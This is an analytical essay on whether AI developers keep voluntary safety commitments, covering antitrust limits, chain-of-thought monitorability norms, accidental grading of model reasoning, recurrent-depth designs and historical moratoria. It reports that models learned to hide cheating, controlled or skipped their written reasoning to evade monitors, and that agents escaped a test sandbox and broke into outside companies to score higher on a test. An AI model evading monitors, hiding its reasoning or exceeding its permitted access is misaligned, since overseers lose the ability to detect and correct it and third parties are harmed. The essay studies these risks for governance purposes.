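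On the other hand, OpenAI kept its method secret, so before September 2024 its rivals could hardly have proposed a rule about it. OpenAI could have proposed one, but that would have revealed what it was working on. After September, developers had little time to agree on a rule, and DeepSeek and Alibaba would have had to join too. Above all, developers did not agree that the technique was dangerous, so companies able to organise a ban might have seen no need for one. For this reason, even the able developers have a probability of 0.6 in the table.

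The starting figure of 40% is also too high here. Organising a ban among rivals in two countries is harder than obeying one, so someone who knew this might have started at 20%. With the same two probabilities, evidence from the race would lower that to about 14%. Such a person is right to be pessimistic, but most of their pessimism comes from what they already believed about rivals and agreements.

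The reply also leads to a different conclusion from the original argument. If developers cannot organise a ban, somebody else has to, and Cohen and his co-authors proposed that governments do it. Developers might still obey a law even if they are very bad at making rules for one another.

### The legal risk of agreeing

An agreement between rivals to slow down together might also be illegal. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, usually without considering any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. A joint promise not to build or release reasoning models would look a lot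 like an agreement to restrict output.

Felstead applies these rules to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how they arrange this:

- If each developer pauses of its own accord, perhaps under public pressure, the risk is small, because there is no agreement.
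- If the developers sign a contract to pause, the risk is considerable, and a court might find the contract illegal *per se*.
- If each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, one company's failed test still stops another company's work. An independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

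Even OpenAI's charter might cause trouble. It promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but could hardly help a rival without some agreement with it.

The law became less clear during the race. Since 2000, guidelines had explained how the two federal antitrust agencies would assess collaboration between competitors. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, the month Google released its first reasoning model and OpenAI announced o3. The agencies were still working on replacements in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Pauses are among the legally riskiest forms of safety collaboration. Felstead thinks courts would probably allow most forms, but that uncertainty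 alone can deter companies from trying.

Events in 2026 showed that the risk was real. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of the most capable AI. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that he acknowledged some useful kinds of coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Six days later, consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google, alleging an illegal deal to slow down. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI* reports the plaintiffs' claim that a slowdown would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable.

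*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. These included Amodei's remark about a waiver and a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company would not wait for one. The suit may well fail, but it was still pending in mid-November, when a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case.

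A good motive might not protect the companies under antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court heard a case about a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected this defence. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists, thought that the decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition.

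Still, antitrust law is only a partial excuse. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Current and former antitrust officials have mostly agreed that existing law allows legitimate cooperation. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet with any leading AI developer that had a concern, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports. But these assurances were about safety cooperation in general. The official cybersecurity guidance that might serve as a model covers sharing technical information about threats, and may not cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

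Antitrust law also allows a developer to hold back alone or to ask the government for a law that binds all developers. By November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were citing their own decisions to pause the testing and release of some models, as Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. So the Sherman Act helps explain why developers made no private pact about reasoning models in 2024, but not why none of them gave up the models or campaigned for a ban.

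### Sincere beliefs and convenient ones

If a developer sincerely thought reasoning models were safer than the alternatives, releasing one was not a failure of restraint, and the developer had no reason to seek a rule against it. If all six developers thought this, the race tested none of the three abilities.

But the belief was also convenient. A company that expects to profit from a product has a strong incentive to find the safety case for it persuasive, and can deceive itself without lying to anyone. Developers' safety claims may have been rationalisations of a decision they had already made for commercial reasons.

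Critics have raised the same suspicion about requests to slow down. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

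These suspicions are reasonable, but a critic who sees rationalisation both when developers speed up and when they propose to slow down needs evidence that distinguishes sincere developers from rationalising ones. A public safety claim is poor evidence because both kinds would make one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sincere developer would make such a claim with probability 0.9 and a rationalising one with probability 0.8. A critic who was 50% confident that a developer was sincere would become only 53% confident after hearing the claim. A major sacrifice for safety would be much better evidence. If sincere developers made one with probability 0.5 and rationalising developers with probability 0.1, the critic's confidence would rise from 50% to 83%.

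OpenAI's record on such concessions is mixed. It hid the chain of thought from the judge, which is some evidence of sincerity because OpenAI gave up a chance to make the reasoning look better behaved. But it also hid the raw reasoning from outside researchers, which counts against its sincerity.

Records from before the decision to train o1 would be more revealing. If safety influenced the decision, they should show people asking whether reasoning models were safer than other designs. If the safety argument appears only in drafts of the launch announcement, it was probably a rationalisation. Such records could still emerge. Baker Botts expects a Federal Trade Commission investigation of several AI companies to compel testimony and documents, although the investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices and consumer risks.

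A third kind of evidence is how a developer responds to evidence against its belief. A sincere developer should be willing to state in advance which result would change its mind, and then act on that result. OpenAI passed part of this test when it disclosed the drop in Astra's monitorability, but it did not specify its limit and instead justified the release by Astra's better alignment. A developer that switches to another safety argument whenever one weakens may be responding honestly to new evidence, or it may be rationalising.

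Rationalisation matters most for the original argument because it could continue under a ban. A company that can persuade itself that a profitable model is safe may also persuade itself that the ban does not cover the model. The word "designed" in the *Science* article's definition would allow this.

In the game, this kind of argument reduces *p*, because a developer pays the penalty only if the authorities notice its system and also decide that the ban covers it. Suppose they would notice it with probability 0.8. If the definition is clear, *p* is 0.8 and the penalty has to exceed 2.5. If the definition has a loophole that would let the developer's lawyers win three times out of four, *p* falls to 0.2 and the penalty has to exceed 10, so the loophole can undo a fourfold increase in the penalty.

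A larger fine also won't deter a developer that sincerely believes its model falls outside the ban, because that developer expects to pay nothing. To stop it, someone else would have to decide before training began whether the ban covered the planned model. In 2024, no outsider could have decided this about o1 unless OpenAI had told them how it worked.

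## Have AI developers kept the rules they did accept?

The developers in the race had made several promises by 2025, though none had legal force. A company that broke one risked little beyond embarrassment, so a broken promise doesn't prove that the company would defy a law with heavy fines. Keeping a promise is stronger evidence of restraint, at least if it required a large sacrifice.

### Reports that came late

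In both the White House and the Seoul commitments, developers promised to report publicly on new models, and the White House version also covered safety tests. Neither document set a deadline for these reports. In 2025, three developers released a reasoning model, or a product built on one, weeks before publishing its safety report.

| Product | Released | Safety report | Days later | What the company's side said |
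|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | The report would come with wider access |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | The release was experimental |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 | An adviser said xAI had run tests |

OpenAI has the best defence for releasing a tool before its system card. It first offered deep research, which uses a version of o3 to search the web and write reports, to subscribers on its most expensive plan. It said at launch that it would publish the system card when it opened the tool to more people, and it did.

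Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not yet published a report because it considered the release experimental, although anyone could use the model. The first report was short and gave little detail about dangerous capabilities. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitment. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

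xAI had not joined the White House commitments, but it had signed in Seoul. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it for releasing Grok 4 without any account of its safety testing. xAI was also late with the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. It published a draft in February 2025, said a revised version would follow within three months, and took six.

All three reports were eventually published, and neither text set a deadline, so none of the companies clearly broke its commitment. But Google avoided an awkward duty for three weeks by deciding what counted as a release. A developer could avoid a loosely defined ban in the same way.

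The promise to test models before release had a similar gap. The White House commitments required testing but set no minimum length, so a few days would satisfy them. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI sometimes gave staff and outside testers only days to examine a new model, when they had previously had months. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. METR's earlier six-day test of o1-preview had shown how little testers can rule out in that time.

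In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that had joined the commitments on what they disclosed about their compliance. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against thieves, so a low score is not proof of a broken promise. The low scores do show that outsiders often could not check whether a company had kept its promise.

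### Rules rewritten under competition

A company can also change a rule it finds inconvenient. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which added that OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly.

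In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

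Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included the change in a list of reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as supporting a California safety law, refusing to sell to companies based in China and delaying the release of its Mythos model. The blogger, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees that these were substantial sacrifices. In a later essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei conceded "many mistakes" but said that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

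Those sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, but they don't replace the pledge. A promise to pause matters only when pausing has serious drawbacks, and one that lapses when rivals are close won't apply in a race.

The two rewrites also support a more hopeful reading. Both companies made their restraint depend on what rivals do, like a player in the earlier game who would hold back if the other player did too. Such a company might welcome a ban that bound everyone. But each company judges for itself whether its rivals have made restraint pointless, and commercial pressure will make that easy to believe. A law would take away both this judgement and the company's power to rewrite the rule.

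### A norm with an escape clause

The rule most relevant to reasoning models is newer than the race to build them. It concerns grading the chain of thought, which means letting the training reward depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. In a March 2025 OpenAI experiment, this taught a model to hide its cheating. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published that July, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) tried to turn such findings into shared advice.

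The paper had 41 authors, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, but none from xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. They signed as individuals and noted on the first page that their employers did not necessarily share their views, so no company had yet accepted anything the paper proposed.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability" asked developers to devise tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. It did not ask for a ban on grading the chain of thought, and said a developer might be right to grade it if doing so made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor. It also warned that a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could get in the way of better safety methods.

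A simple ban on grading the reasoning would also have left gaps, because training can affect the reasoning even when no grader reads it. Rewarding polite final answers changes parts of the network that also produce the reasoning, so the reasoning may become more polite too. And if a developer reads the chain of thought to find tasks on which models cheat, then repairs those tasks, the cheating that survives over several training runs will tend to be the kind that models don't write about.

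The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) gave the advice an industry body's backing on 27 January 2026. Two of its recommendations concern how developers build models:

- "All else equal", they should prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".
- "All else equal", they should prefer designs that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, until researchers can read a model's internal workings about as well.

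The brief adds that other considerations may override its recommendations. It also does not recommend that developers publish their models' raw reasoning, because publishing it would give developers a reason to tidy it up.

The difference between this norm and a prohibition is easy to write down. Let *G* be everything a developer gains from a change in training or design, *M* the monitorability it loses, and *w* the importance it gives to monitorability. Under the Forum's norm, the developer goes ahead if

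*G* > *w* × *M*.

Under a prohibition, a developer stops once *M* passes a fixed limit, however large *G* is. The Forum's brief lets each developer choose *w*, so a developer can make almost any decision comply. A developer would clearly violate the norm only by giving up monitorability for nothing, which nobody does on purpose.

This suits the evidence, which is still thin, but it makes the norm a poor test of whether developers follow rules. It is more useful to ask whether they did what they said they were doing. Anthropic and OpenAI both intended to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought, but both failed.

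### Graders that saw the reasoning

Anthropic reported its failure in an April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had given the reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes, or attempts at a task. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

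It is unclear how much harm this error did. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total would give the same score whether or not it saw the model's reasoning. But in some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which score text by how much people are expected to like it. A preference model might well give an attempt a lower score if the reasoning included a plan to cut corners. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the model's reasoning, but thought it might have made the model somewhat better at reasoning opaquely or keeping secrets.

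Anthropic has described which tasks and models the error affected, but not how anyone discovered it, and it redacted part of the description to protect intellectual property. An earlier, much smaller error had exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of its training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to prevent this.

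An error in 8% of episodes is not hard to find. If someone had inspected 100 episodes chosen at random, the chance of including at least one affected episode would have been

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ = 99.98%.

The inspector would have had to know that exposed reasoning was a fault. The error could have affected one model before anyone had a full set of episodes to sample, but how it reached three models is harder to explain.

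OpenAI found its own errors by building a system that automatically detects when training has graded a chain of thought, and running it on past training. The system showed that, for several recent models, language models acting as graders had been able to read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader had scored about 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI disclosed the errors in May 2026, after sending a draft to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned.

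OpenAI argued that the damage was probably small. It said that access to the reasoning had not changed the graders' scores in any easily measurable way, and that the models' monitorability had stayed about the same through the affected training. The company also repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on monitorability.

Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news had caused him. His remaining doubt is about rare events. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote about wanting power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and that the grader lowered its score each time. The share of all attempts with this penalty would be

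0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015,

or 15 in a million. The average monitorability score would hardly move, but the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, and its developers would lose their best evidence that it had one. The reviewer considered suppression of this general kind unlikely, at perhaps 3%.

Whether 15 in a million is enough depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer thought the run might be so large that even this small share exceeded nearly all the training in published experiments on the subject. But he put the share at 150 in a million, ten times what his assumptions give, so his worry is somewhat weaker than he suggests.

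The review also shows how much outsiders depend on a company's goodwill. OpenAI edited its post to answer the reviewer's most important questions, but he still wrote that it would not convince anyone who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

### Broken intent and failed execution

A developer might grade the chain of thought deliberately, because it has decided that the benefit outweighs the loss, or accidentally, because a programmer passed the wrong text to a grader. The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI look like accidents. Neither company had much to gain from them, and both published facts that outsiders could not easily have discovered. The early case of Opus 4 fits neither description well, because Anthropic had not yet decided what it wanted and so had no intention to break or fail to carry out.

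Anthropic also reported an exception that it did not call an error, so its rule was evidently not absolute. Some of the example data for Mythos Preview came from transcripts of older models, and the filters that selected those transcripts could read the models' chains of thought. Such filtering puts less pressure on the reasoning than rewards do, but it still favours some kinds of reasoning over others.

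One reason may be that the company relied less on the chain of thought than OpenAI did. In the same risk assessment, Anthropic wrote that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. It claimed only that a model probably isn't doing long, step-by-step thinking about a subject its written reasoning never mentions. An error that weakens a minor safeguard is less alarming than one that weakens the main safeguard, but the safeguard's minor role may also be why nobody was looking for the error.

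Good intentions are of little use if a company cannot carry them out. Redwood Research quotes two critics of the Anthropic incidents who argue that similar mistakes could be fatal with more capable models, and that they will become more likely as companies hand their research over to AI. OpenAI's detection system is an improvement because it may catch the next error before the error affects a model. Anthropic does not mention an equivalent system in its account of its own error.

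These incidents show that a company willing to obey a ban must also know what happens in its own training, across many teams and thousands of automatically graded tasks. A fine cannot deter a mistake, but it can make checks worth paying for. If a check costs *c* and lowers the chance of a violation by *d*, a company that cares only about money will pay for it when *d* × F exceeds *c*, where F is the fine. Under a voluntary norm, F is close to zero, so a company will check only if it cares about the norm for other reasons.

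Redwood's reviewer cautions against focusing on the accidental grading alone. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text from older ones, which can pass on bad reasoning habits, and rewarding good final answers can also affect reasoning. Either may matter more than the accidental grading did. A developer could obey a strict ban on grading reasoning and still produce a model whose reasoning nobody can use.

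### Four steps towards unreadable reasoning

In a comment under *o1 is a bad idea*, Kokotajlo ranked four designs and said he expected companies to "gleefully progress down this chain", rationalising each step as safe. The comment is almost certainly his, since its writer mentions "my docs" on techniques that the previous commenter had credited to him. But he also thought research on faithful reasoning might hold companies at the second step for some time, possibly until they built human-level AI.

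The table compares the four steps with what was known about released models at the end of 2026. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Step | Design | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary language models with a little human feedback | Leading developers had moved past it |
| 2 | Long chains of thought, with measures to keep them faithful | Partly: both companies tried not to grade the reasoning, with lapses |
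| 3 | Long chains of thought that turn into a private language | Not found in the main tests, though models could leave more out |
| 4 | Reasoning in numbers, without having to pass through text | Not reached, but OpenAI had reportedly taken a step towards it |

The third step has not happened in the way the comment described. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview by replacing its reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. If the model had been hiding information in its choice of words, the paraphrase should have removed it and caused the model to solve fewer problems, but its performance did not drop. OpenAI likewise saw no sign that Astra concealed messages in ordinary-looking text.

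Models seem able to think a little without using the content of their words. Anthropic found that recent Claude models benefit slightly from writing filler, such as a repeated "1 2 3", in place of reasoning. They apparently use the extra processing time for hidden computation. But this computation happens almost entirely in parallel, so its steps can't build on one another as the steps of written reasoning do.

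The larger change was in what models leave out of their reasoning and how well they can control it. OpenAI instructed its models to alter their reasoning in specified ways and measured how often they succeeded. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, for chains of thought of about a thousand tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra used its tools without writing any reasoning. So readable reasoning was becoming less informative without turning into a private language, a change the four steps did not cover.

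### How close Astra comes to the fourth step

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, *The Information* reported that the model used a new design called recurrent depth. The report alarmed people for reasons that depend on how text limits an ordinary model.

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, probably about 100 in the largest models. Information moves only upwards through the stack, so the model can build on a conclusion from the top layer only by writing something down and reading it back in at the bottom. Korbak and colleagues consider this the main reason to expect readable reasoning on hard problems, because a long chain of steps has to pass through the text at some point.

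Recurrent depth loosens the limit by sending the output of some layers back through the same layers before the model writes its next token. Suppose that a model has 100 layers and runs 40 of them three times. Each token then gets

60 + (3 × 40) = 180

layers of processing instead of 100. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published Astra's. The model can do more between one written word and the next, but it still has to write the word.

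At the fourth step, a model would pass its internal numbers directly from each token to the next, so it could work through 1,000 tokens, or 100,000 layers, without putting a thought into words. Researchers call this "neuralese". Kokotajlo and his co-authors included it in their 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* recalls that some readers accused them of misleading people by doing so. At 180 layers, Astra was much closer to 100 than to 100,000, so on this comparison it had not reached the fourth step.

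The news still drew fierce criticism. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because rivals might copy the technique and take it further (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*).

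Adler's word "redline" is too strong for what the industry had written down. In its brief, the Forum asks developers to prefer designs that need written reasoning if all else is equal, which it wasn't here. Kahn reports that in some studies looped designs matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy. OpenAI could therefore say that the gains outweighed the loss, and nobody could use the brief to overrule it. But Adler's reaction shows that at least one well-informed person had taken the norm for a firm rule, and a vague norm mistaken for a firm one can reassure people more than it should.

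### Whether OpenAI rationalised the change

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the design, writing that the company cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. He and his colleagues said they had limited the use of recurrent depth to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons other than changes in architecture. Gizmodo noted that, on the day of the report, OpenAI also announced additional monitoring of its new model's reasoning.

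Kokotajlo replied that even if OpenAI went no further, others might. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Both men had signed the July 2025 paper, which suggested that developers who adopt a design without monitorable reasoning should explain why in the system card. Astra's design does not quite fit that description, but a similar explanation would have been useful. In early September, Pachocki was still promising to share details of the architecture.

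OpenAI's own research supported his prediction in November. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Pachocki and colleagues (2026), examines how much models can do without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Both abilities make monitoring harder. Better basic training improved the first, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve the second. Some changes in architecture also helped models reason without writing, which partly supports the critics. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

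OpenAI published a forecast that its own safeguard will weaken, which a company telling itself that everything was fine would be unlikely to do. The first half of Kokotajlo's prediction, about direction, has held up better than the second, about self-deception. But a company can be open about a risk and still have a poor excuse for adding to it. If monitoring was going to get harder anyway, OpenAI had more reason to avoid a design that might speed that up.

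People inside the company seem to have argued along these lines. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all signed the 2025 paper before joining. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that they had been raising concerns about keeping models' reasoning legible. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns. The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Nobody outside can tell which account is right, so the dismissals are weak evidence that OpenAI was silencing its critics.

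### A loss that nobody has to choose

Kokotajlo's forecast treats each step as a decision by a company. Much of the later evidence points to something less deliberate. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects data on perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower number. Lowering it is the whole aim of pretraining. The post argues that lower perplexity consistently goes with a greater ability to work without written reasoning.

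If so, neither of the Forum's two norms would preserve monitorability for long. A developer could keep every grader away from the reasoning, avoid recurrent depth, and still lose some of its ability to monitor each new model just by making the model better at predicting text. To prevent that, a rule would have to limit the result, for example the length of the tasks a model can complete without writing anything down. draganover asks all leading developers to publish that figure alongside their models' perplexity. By December 2026, OpenAI had published the relationship between the two.

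## What would a fair test look like, and has anything since come close?

The norm on monitorability is too loose to show whether developers would keep a ban. A fair test needs a rule that only responsible developers would keep, and someone who can tell which developers keep it.

### Seven conditions

1. Developers know the rule in advance. Nobody can obey or defy a rule that doesn't exist yet.
2. They agree on what it forbids. Otherwise a developer can do the dangerous thing and sincerely deny having done it.
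3. They believe that the forbidden thing is dangerous. A company that ignores a rule it considers pointless might still keep one it considers vital.
4. Obeying has a real cost. Giving up something unprofitable is no evidence of restraint.
5. The rule binds rivals too. If it doesn't, a company may break it from fear of losing its market, and might have kept a rule that covered everyone.
6. Outsiders can detect breaches. A clean record means little if nobody was able to look.
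7. The rule lasts long enough for temptation to arise.

The condition about belief matters because the pessimistic reading of the race is that developers would go ahead even if they knew planning was dangerous. A developer that breaks a rule it sincerely thinks silly has not shown that. This is so even though many people pay taxes they think unfair and a law with heavy fines doesn't rely on goodwill, which may make the condition look too generous.

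Some invented numbers show how much detection matters. Suppose an observer is 50% confident that a company would keep a rule. If it is the other kind of company, it breaks the rule with probability 0.8, and outsiders discover a breach with probability *d*. When no breach comes to light, the observer's confidence should become

0.5 / [0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8*d*)].

With *d* = 0.9, confidence rises to 78%. With *d* = 0.1, it rises only to 52%, so the clean record provides almost no evidence.

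A very short rule is also a weak test, because it may end before any strong temptation arises. If strong temptations arise at random, once a year on average, the chance of meeting at least one within *t* days is 1 − exp(−*t*/365). That chance is 45% over seven months, which is how long biologists once kept a rule, and 3% over the 11 days that OpenAI paused its training in 2026.

### The moratorium that biologists kept

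In July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms and copying them in bacteria. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. They also asked researchers not to join DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. Two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had developed much of the technique and had a great deal to gain from using it.

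The moratorium lasted seven months and, as far as anyone knows, researchers everywhere observed it. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk.

The rule was fairly easy to keep. A biologist could tell from the letter whether a planned experiment was on the list. Many took the danger seriously, not least because the people in the laboratory would probably have been the first to fall ill. Waiting might delay a paper, but it didn't ruin anyone. Academics also had little to gain from a secret result, because they could earn credit for a forbidden experiment only by publishing it, which would have exposed the breach.

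The temptation to break rules grew once money was involved. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and several groups raced to clone the gene for insulin. That June the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines for the work it funded. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the agency had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the resulting material, and they repeated the work with an approved carrier. The breach was technical and did no known harm, but it came only about two years after the end of a moratorium that the field had apparently kept perfectly.

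Berg and his colleagues paused their recombinant DNA work even though nobody had demonstrated that it was dangerous. Their moratorium shows that experts don't always need proof or full agreement before they hold back, which weakens one of the excuses for the reasoning-model race. But the biologists gave up a few months of academic work that they would have had to publish, whereas AI developers compete for customers and can profit from a training method they keep secret.

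### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Soviet Union had signed it in 1972, and within about two years it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. At its height, the whole Soviet weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

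In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years. Western governments began to grasp the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

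The treaty had no inspectors. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Because the treaty's ban depended on purpose, a weapons factory could pass as a vaccine factory. The United States had renounced its own offensive programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who emigrated in 1992, wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly continuing it. A weapon, unlike a biologist's result, also keeps its value when it is secret.

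An observer in 1978 would have thought the treaty was being kept, which makes it a real example of the *d* = 0.1 case. The Soviet programme also makes the biologists' clean record a little less impressive, since nobody inspected their laboratories either, though their need to publish largely took the place of inspection.

A ban on planning would share several of the treaty's weaknesses. The definition of a long-term planning agent that Cohen and his co-authors proposed also depends partly on what its makers intended. China and the United States would each suspect the other of cheating. A developer could keep a forbidden model for internal use, perhaps to speed up its own research. But a company is much easier to control than a superpower. A court can demand its documents, its staff can resign and talk to reporters, and it cannot veto an investigation.

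### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI developers had much better reasons to believe in the danger than in 2024. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

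OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped several things that they had planned to do.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | What prompted it | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the large run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack | Anthropic paused some training after incidents of its own |
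| Anthropic, August | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Several weeks | Apparently, break-ins by its own models during tests | OpenAI had already paused |
| OpenAI, September | Training its most capable models and running them with tools | 11 days | A research model got onto the internet | No |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Not directly |
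| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment work, not an incident | OpenAI answered with a proposal |

The August pause is the most relevant to reasoning models, because OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the kind of training that had produced them. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety. So a leading developer did pause this training, with no law or agreement requiring it to. But it did so after its own agents had attacked other companies, a much stronger prompt than a warning from researchers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company restarted its largest run on 28 August. It released GPT-6 Astra six days later.

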